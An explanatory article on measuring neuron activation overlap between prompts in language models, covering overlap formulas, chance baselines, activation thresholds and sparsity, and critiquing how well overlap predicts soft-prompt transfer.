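# Using neuron activation overlap to test whether prompts switch on task-relevant behaviour in language models

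## Neurons, prompts and the claim being tested

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing, which is called pretraining. The model can then often do tasks it was not separately trained for, such as judging whether a film review is favourable, if it is given a suitable prompt. A prompt is extra input that steers the model towards a task. To compare two prompts by neuron activation overlap, a researcher records which hidden units become active under each prompt and counts how many are active under both.

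Much of the interest in this measure comes from a hypothesis in *On Transferability of Prompt Tuning for Natural Language Processing* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2021) that prompts work by "stimulating PLM's inner ability distributing among neurons", where PLM stands for pretrained language model. On this view, the model already has the ability when pretraining ends, and the prompt only activates it. If that is right, two prompts for the same task should activate many of the same neurons. Researchers usually want to infer the reverse, that prompts which activate the same neurons share a task, but this doesn't follow automatically.

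### Inside a transformer layer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention block, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward block, which works on each position separately. Both blocks add their output to a running total called the residual stream, so the vector leaving a layer equals the vector that entered it plus the attention and feed-forward outputs (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*). A prompt can therefore affect a neuron at another position only through attention.

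The feed-forward block computes

FFN(x) = f(xK + b₁)V + b₂

Here x is the vector at one position. Multiplying it by the matrix K gives one number for each hidden unit, b₁ adds a fixed offset to each number, and f is the activation function. The simplest choice of f, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The output of f is the list of activations, one per neuron. The matrix V converts that list into a vector of the original size, and b₂ adds a final offset. (Papers often write K in transposed form, which doesn't change the result.) Wang, Wen and colleagues (2022) also define a neuron this way in *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models*, and warn that other researchers have used the word for something different, a single coordinate of the token's vector.

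The same formula is easier to interpret one neuron at a time. Call the i-th column of K the neuron's key, kᵢ, and the i-th row of V its value, vᵢ. Then

FFN(x) = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + b₂, where aᵢ = f(x·kᵢ + b₁ᵢ)

For example, if a block has three neurons whose scores before f are 2, −1 and 0.5, ReLU gives activations of 2, 0 and 0.5, and the block writes 2v₁ + 0.5v₃ + b₂ into the residual stream. The activation pattern, with 1 for a neuron above zero and 0 for the rest, is 1, 0, 1. The pattern omits how active each neuron was, so neurons 1 and 3 both get a 1 even though neuron 1 was four times as active.

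Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, gave this arithmetic its best-known interpretation. In it, each key detects a pattern, and x·kᵢ is large when the text so far resembles that pattern. The value is what the neuron then adds to the output. To test whether keys detect patterns, they took a 16-layer model with 4,096 neurons per layer, sampled ten neurons from each layer, and retrieved the 25 passages of training text that activated each one most strongly. Graduate students then looked for patterns that recurred in at least three of the 25 passages. They found at least one for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. The patterns included text ending in "substitutes" for a neuron in the first layer and text about television shows for one in the last.

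The evidence for values is weaker. Geva and colleagues converted each value into a ranking of possible next words and checked whether the top word matched the next word in the passage that most activated the neuron. This almost never happened in the lowest ten layers. Agreement rose to about 3.5% in the layers above, far more than the 0.0004% expected from random guessing, but most neurons still had no match. They also found that a typical input activates between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer, so the layer's output is usually a blend of hundreds of contributions. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top word differed from the top word of every neuron in it.

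These findings may not fully carry over to activation overlap. The students labelled each neuron from the passages where it was most active, but an activation pattern with a threshold of zero also counts neurons that are barely active, and nobody showed that a weak activation means the same thing as a strong one. Later work on newer models also found the neurons harder to interpret. In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 neurons from a middle layer of Google's Gemma-2-2B, and their annotator saw no clear pattern in 36 of them. Their standard was probably stricter than the earlier study's, which required a pattern in only three of 25 passages. Sparse autoencoders, separately trained networks that re-express a model's activations as a list of features meant to be easier to interpret, did no better on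 the same test, with 35 of 50 features uninterpretable.

Neurons are still a reasonable thing to study, though a messy one. Arora and colleagues found that about 200 neurons could account almost fully for how Meta's Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects, an account roughly as compact as the one from sparse autoencoders. Ye and colleagues point out that modern feed-forward blocks, unlike those in the early work, are gated, meaning that each activation is the product of two numbers computed from x. The key-value reading still holds, but the product can be well below zero, and a neuron with a negative activation still writes its value to the output with the sign reversed, so a positive activation no longer distinguishes the neurons that contribute from those that do not.

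### Written prompts and soft prompts

Many of the early overlap studies used RoBERTa, a masked language model, which learns by filling in blanks. During training, RoBERTa's predecessor *BERT* (2018) predicts 15% of the tokens in each batch, and a special mask token replaces most of these. For example, "my dog is hairy" becomes "my dog is [MASK]". The model makes its prediction at the location of the mask token, called the mask position.

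Gao, Fisch and Chen (2020), in *Making Pre-trained Language Models Better Few-shot Learners*, show how a blank can do the work of a classifier. They take a review such as "No reason to watch it.", add "It was ___.", and compare the probabilities of "great" and "terrible" in the blank. A masked model reads the text on both sides of a blank, so the prompt can equally well stand in front:

*The film was ___. No reason to watch it.*

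With a prompt written by Gao and colleagues and no training on the task, the large version of RoBERTa correctly classified 83.6% of film-review sentences on SST-2, a standard test. Always giving the more common answer scores 50.9%. They took the difference as a sign of knowledge already encoded in the model, which seems fair for sentiment, since none of the weights had changed. But the model scored only 51.4% on telling subjective sentences from objective ones, where guessing gives 50%. It could be that the model lacks this ability or that the prompt fails to bring it out.

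A prompt can consist of trained vectors instead of words. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) placed a short row of trainable vectors, called a soft prompt, in front of the vectors for the input text. Prompt tuning adjusts the soft prompt by gradient descent to make the right answers more probable, and leaves the model's weights fixed. For the largest T5 model, which has 11 billion parameters, a soft prompt of five vectors has only 20,480 numbers to train. With this model and the default length of 100 vectors, prompt tuning matched full retraining on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks, but it fell behind with smaller models. For RoBERTa, Su and colleagues put the mask token first, then the soft prompt, then the input, so the film example becomes the mask token, the trained vectors and "No reason to watch it."

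It is hard to work out what a soft prompt means by inspecting it. Lester and colleagues looked up the vocabulary words nearest to each trained vector and found tight clusters ("technology", "technologies", "technological"), but the sequence as a whole made little sense. *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts* (2026) similarly reports that the vectors in a 256-vector prompt for mathematics cannot be read as words, and that written instructions with the same intent do not reproduce the prompt's effect. This makes it appealing to look at how the model responds instead. Soft prompts need access to a model's internals, and according to *Efficient Prompting Methods for Large Language Models* (2024), research on them slowed once many leading models became closed.

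### Why look at neurons?

Prompt tuning leaves K, V and all the other weights unchanged, so a soft prompt can work only by changing the network's activations. This suggests that the network could already do the task. *Skill Neologisms* (2026) summarises the theoretical work in roughly this way: the new task must be similar enough to those in pretraining that the weights already contain the circuits it needs.

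This conclusion is a little hasty. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) found that soft prompts can steer even untrained networks very effectively, although such networks have no learned ability to stimulate. Prompting had limits, as no prompt could optimally adapt a model pretrained on coins of uniformly random bias to a mixture of just two coins. Still, a soft prompt's success is weak evidence that it has activated something learned in pretraining, and better evidence has to come from inside the model. Su and colleagues studied feed-forward neurons because Geva and colleagues, among others, had linked these neurons' activity to specific model behaviour.

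### Three things "switching on a task" can mean

Suppose a researcher puts the sentiment prompt before the film review, sees a distinctive set of neurons fire, and announces that the prompt has switched on sentiment analysis. That sentence could mean any of these:

1. The prompt changes which neurons fire.
2. The activation pattern carries information about the task.
3. The neurons in the pattern produce the task behaviour.

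Overlap measures (1) directly. How far it also supports (2) and (3) is the question for the studies that use it.

Checking (1) takes two runs. The researcher records the activation pattern at the mask position for "The film was ___. No reason to watch it.", then replaces the prompt with "This text is about ___." and records it again. If the lists of ones and zeros differ, the prompt has changed which neurons fire. Almost any change of prompt will pass this test, because a different input gives a different x, and some of the thousands of neurons will cross the threshold whether the new prompt names a task or is nonsense. The result also depends on the position at which activations are compared. *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts* found that its mathematics prompt acted mainly through response tokens attending to it directly, and much less by changing how the model processed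 the question. A comparison at the question tokens could miss most of such a prompt's effect.

For (2), an activation pattern can carry two kinds of information that are easy to confuse. One is about the task, such as whether the prompt asked for sentiment or topic. The other is about the answer, such as whether a review is positive or negative. In the smaller version of RoBERTa, Wang and colleagues found a neuron that carries information about the answer. Its activation at the soft-prompt positions tends to be much higher when the sentence is positive than when it is negative. They call such neurons skill neurons. Information about the task needs more careful interpretation, because two sentiment prompts may also share words, length or format. A neuron that responds to the word "film" would help identify the sentiment prompt even though it has nothing to do with sentiment.

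Neither kind of information shows that the model uses the neuron. Testing (3) requires intervening on the neuron. In the film example, a researcher would switch off the supposed sentiment neurons and check whether the model stops preferring "terrible", then check that switching off the same number of randomly chosen neurons doesn't change its answer.

*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) gives a convincing example of linking neurons to a behaviour. They searched Llama-3.1-8B for groups of neurons that are repeatedly influential together, correcting for neurons that appear together only because each is influential on many prompts. One group of six neurons, spread over six layers, makes the model favour words beginning with a vowel after "an". Setting all six to zero changed the model's predictions by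 a median KL divergence of 4.99, where zero means no change, while removing six random neurons did almost nothing. They then kept the six, plus four neurons that are influential on a large share of all prompts, and removed the rest of the 86,016 neurons in those layers. The median change was only 0.053. The group is therefore necessary for the behaviour and, within those layers, close to sufficient.

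Removing any one of the six neurons had hardly any effect because the others compensated. A researcher who tested them one at a time would have wrongly concluded that none of them mattered. Even with groups of up to 128 neurons, the method could account for at least one layer's contribution on just 10.3% of new prompts, and for twelve or more layers on 3.3%. Many of the behaviours it did explain, such as closing a bracket or completing the phrase "each other", are also much narrower than judging a film review.

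## How neuron overlap is calculated and how much arises by chance

An overlap rate depends on five choices: which token position to read, what to record there, when a neuron counts as active, which layers to include and which formula to apply. Published studies differ on several of these, so their overlap rates can rarely be compared directly.

### From a prompt to an activation pattern

In a masked model such as RoBERTa, Su and colleagues read the activations at the mask position, with a threshold of zero. This position is the blank in the earlier example prompts, "The film was ___." and "This text is about ___." For T5, which writes its answer token by token, they used the first position of the decoder, which generates the output. They expected the positions that produce output to be more specific to the task than the others.

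They also left out the input text, giving the model only the soft prompt, a token marking the start of a sentence and, for RoBERTa, the mask token. This conveniently gives each prompt exactly one activation pattern, but different neurons could fire once an input such as a film review is added.

Studies that keep the inputs get one activation pattern per input, so they need a way to combine results across inputs. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2023), in *LabelPrompt*, calculate an overlap rate for each input and then average the rates. Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023), in *Unnatural language processing*, merge the patterns before calculating overlap. They take a template such as "[X] belongs to the continent of [Y]", fill in up to 1,000 different subjects for X, and count a neuron as active for the template if its activation is above zero for more than 20% of the subjects (a frequency threshold).

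Merging activations across subjects reduces the influence of any single input, but it can also create overlap. Suppose a neuron fires only for subjects 1 to 300 under one template and only for subjects 301 to 600 under another. It counts as shared because it is active for both templates, even though it never fires under both for the same subject.

The choice of layers can greatly affect the overlap rate. Su and colleagues join the activation patterns of several layers into one long pattern. They mostly used the top three layers, because activation in the lower layers was similar for every task. With the same prompts and formula, the average overlap rate between different types of task in RoBERTa-large was 21.4% in the top three layers and 39.1% in the bottom three.

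### Four formulas

Write A for the set of neurons active under the first prompt and B for the set active under the second. |A| is the number of neurons in A, A∩B is the set of neurons active under both prompts, and A∪B is the set active under at least one. The four scores are:

cosine = |A∩B| / √(|A| × |B|)

Jaccard = |A∩B| / |A∪B|

shared-over-sum = |A∩B| / (|A| + |B|)

one-sided = |A∩B| / |A|

The cosine score treats the two lists of ones and zeros as vectors and takes the cosine of the angle between them, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. The dot product adds 1 for every neuron active in both lists, so it equals |A∩B|. A vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so the lengths are √|A| and √|B|, and the score is |A∩B| / √(|A||B|). Su and colleagues use this score and call it ON, for "overlapping rate of activated neurons".

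Kervadec and colleagues use Jaccard overlap. *LabelPrompt* uses the shared-over-sum score and also names it ON, which invites confusion. Two identical patterns have a cosine of 1, but their shared-over-sum score is |A| / 2|A|, or 0.5, and no pair can score higher. An ON of 0.4 is therefore close to the maximum in one paper and fairly modest in the other. (Doubling the shared-over-sum score gives the Dice coefficient, a standard measure that runs from 0 to 1.)

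As an example, take a layer with 1,000 neurons. The first prompt activates 100 of them, the second activates 80, and 40 are active under both. The number active under at least one prompt is 100 + 80 − 40 = 140. The scores are then

cosine = 40 / √8,000 = 0.447

Jaccard = 40 / 140 = 0.286

shared-over-sum = 40 / 180 = 0.222

one-sided = 40 / 100 = 0.40, or 40 / 80 = 0.50 when dividing by |B|

So the same two patterns overlap by 22% or by 50%, depending on the formula. Jaccard equals s / (1 − s), where s is the shared-over-sum score, so choosing between these two formulas doesn't change how pairs of prompts rank. Cosine can rank them differently. Suppose a third prompt activates only 20 neurons, all of them among the first prompt's 100. Its cosine with the first prompt is 20 / √2,000, which is again 0.447, but its Jaccard overlap is 0.20. The second and third prompts are therefore equally similar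 to the first by cosine, but the second is more similar by Jaccard.

The one-sided score suits questions in which one pattern is the reference, such as how many of the sentiment prompt's neurons also fire under a new prompt. However, a prompt that activates every neuron gets a perfect score. If B contained all 1,000 neurons, the one-sided score would be 1, while cosine would be 0.32 and Jaccard 0.10. Reporting the score in both directions solves this problem. The cosine score is the geometric mean of the two one-sided scores (√(0.40 × 0.50) = 0.447).

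### Overlap between unrelated patterns

Two unrelated activation patterns will share some neurons because both come from the same limited set. None of the three papers reports how much overlap to expect by chance, although Su and colleagues compare prompts for the same task with prompts for different tasks, which provides a partial baseline.

The simplest estimate assumes that each of N neurons fires with the same probability p under either prompt, independently of everything else. Each pattern then has about Np active neurons. A given neuron is active in both with probability p², so the patterns share about Np² neurons. Putting these numbers into the formulas gives

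cosine: Np² / Np = p

Jaccard: Np² / (2Np − Np²) = p / (2 − p)

shared-over-sum: Np² / 2Np = p / 2

For two unrelated patterns, the one-sided score is also about p, the fraction of neurons that are active. A cosine of 0.5 is therefore at chance level if half of all neurons are active, but ten times the chance level if only 5% are.

In the worked example, the sizes of both patterns are known, so the estimate can be more exact. If the second prompt's 80 neurons were a random draw from the 1,000, each would have a 10% chance of being among the first prompt's 100, and the expected number of shared neurons would be 8. The variance is 80 × 0.1 × 0.9 × (920/999), or about 6.6, so the standard deviation is about 2.6. The observed overlap of 40 neurons is about 12 standard deviations above the expected 8, so by this estimate the two patterns are clearly related.

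That conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that all neurons are equally likely to fire. Suppose instead that 30 of the neurons fire for every input, so both patterns include them. Of the remaining 970 neurons, the first prompt activates 70 and the second activates 50, so the patterns should share another 70 × 50 / 970 ≈ 3.6 by chance. The expected total is now 33.6, with a standard deviation of about 1.8, so an overlap of 40 is only about 3.6 standard deviations above it.

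| Score | Observed (40 shared) | Chance, equal firing rates (8 shared) | Chance, 30 neurons always active (33.6 shared) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.447 | 0.089 | 0.376 |
| Jaccard | 0.286 | 0.047 | 0.230 |
| Shared-over-sum | 0.222 | 0.044 | 0.187 |
| One-sided, dividing by the size of A | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.34 |

A cosine of 0.447 is still above chance when the chance level is 0.376, but by much less than when it is 0.089. At the higher chance level, most of the overlap has nothing to do with what the two prompts have in common.

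The general rule covers both cases. If neuron i fires with probability pᵢ under prompts like the first and qᵢ under prompts like the second, then

expected number of shared neurons = p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … + pₙqₙ = Σ pᵢqᵢ

With unequal rates, this sum is larger than the simple estimate whenever the neurons that fire often under one prompt also tend to fire often under the other, which is very likely within a single network. The sum is also larger when a researcher joins layers that differ in the share of neurons they activate. For example, if two layers of equal size have 30% and 2% of their neurons active, the average is 16%, but the expected cosine for the joined pattern is 0.28.

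*MoEfication* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gives direct evidence that firing rates are uneven. It divided the feed-forward layers of T5 into groups of neurons that tend to fire together, so that the model could skip the groups an input didn't need. In the smallest T5, each encoder layer had 64 groups of 32 neurons, and the model used 20% of the groups for each input. If use were even, the model would have chosen every group for 20% of inputs, but it chose some for over 80% and others for fewer than 10%. All the inputs came from SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, so some of the popular groups could be specific to film reviews or to sentiment, although the paper describes them as general groups that work for most inputs.

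Estimates of pᵢ and qᵢ have the same ambiguity, because they come from running the model on a collection of other prompts and counting how often each neuron fires, and the counts depend on the collection. A baseline built from ordinary text accounts for neurons that fire for nearly everything. A baseline built from prompts with the same length and format as the two under comparison also accounts for neurons that respond to format, so the test is stricter. If the collection contains only sentiment prompts, the baseline includes neurons that respond to sentiment, and the test could miss the sentiment-related overlap the researcher is looking for.

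In addition, neurons do not fire independently. *MoEfication* relies on this when it groups neurons that fire together. Correlated firing does not change the expected overlap, but it makes the overlap more variable. If the 1,000 neurons formed 100 groups of ten, and the neurons in each group always fired together, the expected overlap would still be 8, but the standard deviation would rise from 2.6 to 8.2. An overlap of 40 would then be about 4 standard deviations above chance instead of 12.

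For this reason, measuring the baseline is usually safer than deriving it. The researcher pairs the sentiment prompt with a few hundred prompts for unrelated tasks, matched for length and format, and calculates the overlap for each pair. If hardly any pairs share 40 or more neurons, an overlap of 40 is unusual. This method requires no assumption about how neurons fire together, but it requires a sensible choice of unrelated tasks.

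Statistical significance is also easy to reach in large models. Imagine the worked example at a hundred times the size, with 100,000 neurons, of which 10,000 are active under one prompt and 8,000 under the other. With equal and independent firing rates, the expected overlap is 800, with a standard deviation of about 26. An observed overlap of 900 would be almost 4 standard deviations above chance, yet the cosine would have risen only from 0.089 to 0.101. It helps to report how far the overlap has moved from its chance level towards its maximum:

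(observed − expected) / (maximum − expected)

In the original example, the maximum overlap is 80, the size of the smaller pattern. The corrected score is 32/72, or 0.44, if all neurons are equally likely to fire. It drops to 6.4/46.4, or 0.14, if 30 of them always fire.

### What counts as active

Zero is a natural threshold for ReLU, and it works equally well for GELU, a smoother function common in models of RoBERTa's generation. GELU multiplies its input z by Φ(z), the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Because Φ(z) is always positive, GELU's output is above zero exactly when z is, as with ReLU. The same inputs therefore produce the same activation pattern under either function, so it makes no difference that Su and colleagues write their formula with ReLU and *LabelPrompt* uses GELU.

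Counting any nonzero output as active would not work for GELU, which gives small negative outputs where ReLU gives zero. A neuron with z = −0.75 outputs −0.17, about three times the size of the output from a neuron with z = 0.1 (0.054). The usual threshold counts the first neuron as inactive and the second as active, although the first contributes more. *MoEfication* avoided the problem by replacing GELU with ReLU in BERT and briefly continuing its pretraining. The modified model's accuracy on SST-2 was 93.1%, compared with 93.5% for the original.

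Gated units are a more serious difficulty. *Prox* (2026) describes SwiGLU as the most widely adopted gated design in modern language models, with Llama 3, Qwen3 and Mistral as examples. In SwiGLU, the activation of neuron i is

aᵢ = SiLU(gᵢ) × uᵢ

where gᵢ and uᵢ are two separate weighted sums of the same input vector, known as the gate and the up-projection. SiLU is another smooth relative of ReLU and, like GELU, keeps the sign of its input. But uᵢ can be positive or negative, so the sign of the product no longer indicates whether the gate is open.

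Suppose one neuron has a gate value of 3 and an up-projection of −2. SiLU(3) is about 2.86, so its activation is about −5.7. A second neuron has a gate value of −1 and an up-projection of −0.5. SiLU(−1) is about −0.27, so its activation is about 0.13. A threshold of zero counts the second neuron as active and the first as inactive, even though the first has an open gate and an activation more than 40 times as large in magnitude.

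One alternative is to look at the gate alone and count a neuron as active when SiLU(gᵢ) is positive. This classifies both neurons sensibly, but it would also count a neuron with a large gate value and an up-projection close to zero, which contributes almost nothing. Another alternative is to use the absolute size of the product. *SGA-Sparse* (2026), which is about speeding models up, points out that the product reflects both the gate and the up-projection but becomes available too late to save the work of computing either. That doesn't matter when the aim is only to compare patterns, so the size of the product seems the better choice. However, it discards the sign, so a neuron with an activation of 5 under one prompt and −5 under the other would count as shared, although it pushes the output in opposite directions. A careful comparison would count a neuron as shared only if the signs match.

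Since hardly any of these products are exactly zero, the researcher still has to decide how large is large enough. Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, compare three rules, all based on absolute size:

- Top-k keeps the k largest activations.
- Top-p keeps the smallest set of activations that together make up at least a fraction p of the total.
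- Max-p keeps every activation that is at least p times the largest one.

The p in top-p and max-p is a setting chosen by the researcher, unrelated to the firing rate p. For a layer with activations of 6, −3, 2, 1, 0.5 and −0.5, the rules select different neurons. Top-k with k = 2 keeps the first two. The absolute values add up to 13, so top-p with p = 0.8 needs a total of at least 10.4 and keeps the first three. Max-p with p = 0.1 keeps the first four. A threshold of zero would keep the first, third, fourth and fifth, but leave out the second, which has the second-largest absolute value.

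Szatkowski and colleagues set the unselected activations to zero and measured how accuracy fell as they kept fewer activations. Top-k and top-p gave very similar results, and max-p was worse in some settings. They preferred top-p because one value of p works across models of different sizes. They warn that rules of this kind may be unstable when a few activations are enormous. In the example, if the first activation were 600 instead of 6, top-p and max-p would each keep only that neuron, while top-k would still keep two.

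Top-k makes overlap easier to calculate because both patterns always contain k neurons. Cosine and the one-sided score therefore both equal the number of shared neurons divided by k, and if all neurons fire equally often, their chance level is k/N. *SGA-Sparse* defines sparsity as 1 − k/N, so at 90% sparsity the chance cosine is 0.10. However, top-k hides any real difference in how many neurons the two prompts activate. If one prompt strongly activates 50 neurons and the other 500, a k of 200 adds 150 weak activations to the first pattern and drops 300 strong ones from the second.

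A frequency threshold, like the 20% rule of Kervadec and colleagues, compares each neuron with a fixed standard over many inputs, so the number that pass can vary. Top-k instead compares neurons with one another on a single input. A frequency threshold also changes how much overlap arises by chance. With 1,000 subjects, a neuron that fires independently on 10% of them will almost never reach the 20% mark, and one that fires on 30% will almost always pass it. The merged pattern is therefore biased towards neurons that fire often, and a neuron that responds to nearly all text will pass under every template. Any baseline for chance overlap also has to be calculated from merged patterns, because firing rates on single inputs would give the wrong value.

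### How sparse the activations are

All these baselines depend on the proportion of active neurons, which varies greatly between models. Researchers usually report activation sparsity, the proportion of neurons that are inactive.

*MoEfication* found that in a fine-tuned T5 with 700 million parameters, 90% of inputs activated fewer than 5% of the neurons. In a version with 3 billion parameters, 80% of inputs activated fewer than 3%. The ReLU version of BERT was slightly less sparse, with more than 80% of inputs activating fewer than 10%. These percentages are lower than both the 10% to 50% that Geva and colleagues had found in their 16-layer model and the roughly 50% that *MoEfication* gives for untrained networks with random weights.

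Most later models switched to SwiGLU or similar designs, which produce almost no exact zeros. *Stochastic activations* (2025) reports that a model with SiLU had none, and that switching to ReLU for the last part of training raised the proportion to about 80%, though the model then performed poorly.

Some recent models use a form of ReLU again, so researchers can still count their zero activations directly. *BitSparse* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) examined Nemotron-H 8B, which uses ReLU followed by squaring. On average, 92.7% of its feed-forward activations were zero, and this figure hardly changed between batches of text. In a small model with 162 million parameters, sparsity rose quickly from about 50% to 82% during training.

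For gated models, Szatkowski and colleagues measure what they call critical sparsity, the largest proportion of activations they can set to zero while the model keeps at least 99% of its original accuracy. For the products in the feed-forward layers, this was 52% in Llama 3.1 8B, 50% in the 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 and 74% in the 27-billion-parameter version. It was 84% in the 27-billion-parameter version further trained to follow instructions.

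Critical sparsity measures how much a model can do without, not how many of its neurons are off. It offers a principled basis for setting the threshold, but its use is limited because it varied considerably from task to task. A threshold that suits a sentiment prompt may be too strict or too lenient for a topic prompt, and comparing the two requires a single rule for both.

The following table converts some of these figures into chance overlap, assuming all neurons are equally likely to fire. Uneven firing rates would usually raise the values, so they are best read as minimums.

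| Model | Threshold | Neurons active | Chance cosine | Chance Jaccard | Chance shared-over-sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, 700 million parameters | Above zero | 5% (most inputs lower) | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Nemotron-H 8B | Above zero | 7% | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Critical sparsity | 26% | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Critical sparsity | 48% | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Critical sparsity | 50% | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

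A cosine of 0.45 would be about six times the chance level in Nemotron-H and slightly below the chance level in Llama 3.1 8B. Raw overlap rates are also hard to compare across model sizes. If the average cosine between prompts were lower in the larger of the two Gemma models, the cause might be that fewer of its neurons are active. Comparisons between early and late stages of training have the same problem.

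In mixture-of-experts models, each feed-forward block consists of many smaller blocks called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. Szatkowski and colleagues studied Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses 8 of its 128 experts for each token, and found that activations within each expert were also sparse. If the router chose experts at random, two tokens would share an average of half an expert per layer, and in about 59% of cases they would share none, so their neuron overlap in that layer would be zero. When they do share an expert, they can share many neurons at once. This is an extreme form of the correlated firing in the earlier example, so it makes sense to report expert overlap separately from neuron overlap within shared experts.

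## Overlap between trained prompts as a predictor of transfer

Training a soft prompt can take much longer than retraining the whole model, so it would help to reuse existing prompts. Prompt transfer is when a prompt trained for one task also works on another without further training. Su and colleagues proposed their overlap rate, the cosine score ON, to predict when this will happen. If prompts that activate the same neurons can replace each other, that would also support their larger claim that overlap is related to what the model does, and not only to which neurons fire.

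### The transfer experiment

Su and colleagues used 17 tasks: six in sentiment analysis, three in natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another), and two each in ethical judgement, paraphrase identification, question answering and summarisation. They tested RoBERTa on only 13 of these, because it fills in a single token, and question answering and summarisation need longer answers. For each task they trained a soft prompt of 100 vectors, then used it unchanged on the other tasks.

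Prompts generally worked well on other tasks of the same type, and a few beat the target task's own prompt, especially when the source task had more training data. On tasks of a different type, they often did no better than randomly generated prompts. In T5-XXL, the largest T5 model, however, prompts for question answering and summarisation worked to some extent on sentiment tasks.

Su and colleagues calculated overlap from the soft prompts alone, without an input sentence. They used the output position in the top three layers, where the patterns are more specific to the task. They do not explicitly say why they left out the input sentence, but omitting it lets them compare prompts for tasks with quite different-looking inputs, such as single sentences and sentence pairs.

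The main alternatives to overlap compare the prompts' vectors directly, without considering how the model responds to them. *SPoT* (2021) treats a trained prompt as a description of its task and measures the similarity of two tasks by the cosine similarity of their prompts. In that paper, using the best of 48 source prompts for each of ten target tasks raised the average score from 74.7 to 80.7, so a good way of choosing prompts is useful. Su and colleagues tested four measures that compare prompt vectors directly. The best one averages the 10,000 cosine similarities between each vector in one prompt and each vector in the other.

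### Same task, same type, different type

The table gives the average overlap for three kinds of prompt pair. Prompts for the same task differ only in their random seed, which sets the starting values for training.

| Prompt pairs | RoBERTa-large, top 3 layers | RoBERTa-large, bottom 3 layers | T5-XXL, top 3 layers | T5-XXL, bottom 3 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same task, different seeds | 39.4% | 42.8% | 62.0% | 80.3% |
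| Different tasks, same type | 28.2% | 43.3% | 52.7% | 75.4% |
| Different types | 21.4% | 39.1% | 46.1% | 76.3% |

Su and colleagues emphasise that neuron activation overlaps more between prompts for the same task than between prompts for different tasks, at 39.4% against 21.4% in RoBERTa-large and 62.0% against 46.1% in T5-XXL. Their different-task pairs all combine tasks of different types, which makes the gap look larger than it would if same-type pairs were included. The same-task overlap of 39.4% in RoBERTa-large is also strikingly low, given that those prompts differ only in their random seed.

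The ordering does not hold in the bottom three layers. Same-type pairs overlap slightly more than same-task pairs in RoBERTa-large, and different-type pairs overlap slightly more than same-type pairs in T5-XXL. Examining RoBERTa-base three layers at a time also showed common neurons in the lower layers and more task-specific ones in the higher layers. Task specificity may not keep rising with depth in every model. *Query-Adaptive Neuron Steering for LLMs* (2026) compared the 500 most active neurons for different subjects and found high overlap in layer 5, the clearest differences between subjects in layer 25, and rising overlap again by layer 35. Anyone applying the measure to a newer model should probably first check which layers work best, rather than assume that the last three do.

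Su and colleagues do not report a chance baseline or the proportion of neurons that are active, so an overlap of 21.4% could be well above chance or no higher than chance. They could easily have measured overlap with the randomly generated prompts they used in the transfer tests.

The average overlap between prompts for different types of task can serve as a makeshift baseline. Overlap between prompts for the same task is 23% of the way from that baseline to full overlap in RoBERTa-large and 29% in T5-XXL. For prompts for different tasks of the same type, the figures are only 9% and 12%, so task type has a small effect on overlap.

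### How well overlap predicts transfer

For each target task, Su and colleagues ranked the source prompts by their similarity to the target's own prompt and again by how well they transferred. They measured the agreement with Spearman's rank correlation. If dᵢ is the difference between a prompt's two ranks, n is the number of prompts and there are no ties, this is

1 − 6Σdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

The result is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Overlap's average score across the target tasks was 0.497 in RoBERTa-large and 0.369 in T5-XXL, compared with 0.447 and 0.335 for the best embedding measure.

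Even with a rank correlation of 0.5, choosing a prompt by its overlap can easily lead to a poor choice. Suppose five prompts rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 by overlap and 2, 1, 5, 4, 3 by transfer. The squared differences add up to 10, so the correlation is 1 − 60/120 = 0.5. The prompt with the highest overlap transfers second best, and the one with the third-highest overlap transfers worst. The squared correlation, a rough measure of how much of the variation in one ranking goes with the other, is about 25% in RoBERTa-large and 14% in T5-XXL.

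Overlap leads the embedding measure by only 0.050 in RoBERTa-large and 0.034 in T5-XXL, with no margin of error for either figure, and the lead depends heavily on the sentiment tasks. On the other tasks, the embedding measure was on average the better predictor in both models. In RoBERTa-large, overlap scored 0.709 on the six sentiment tasks and the embedding measure 0.382, but on the other seven tasks overlap averaged 0.317 and the embedding measure 0.502. In T5-XXL, the averages without the sentiment tasks were 0.337 for overlap and 0.390 for the embedding measure.

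The T5-XXL results may also contain a mistake. Six of the seven correlations for question answering are identical to those for the much smaller T5-base, which looks like a copying error. Without question answering, the lead in T5-XXL shrinks from 0.034 to 0.013.

The smaller models make a better case for overlap:

| Model | Overlap | Best embedding measure | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-small | 0.525 | 0.371 | 0.154 |
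| T5-base | 0.491 | 0.424 | 0.067 |
| T5-XXL | 0.369 | 0.335 | 0.034 |
| RoBERTa-base | 0.648 | 0.517 | 0.131 |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.497 | 0.447 | 0.050 |

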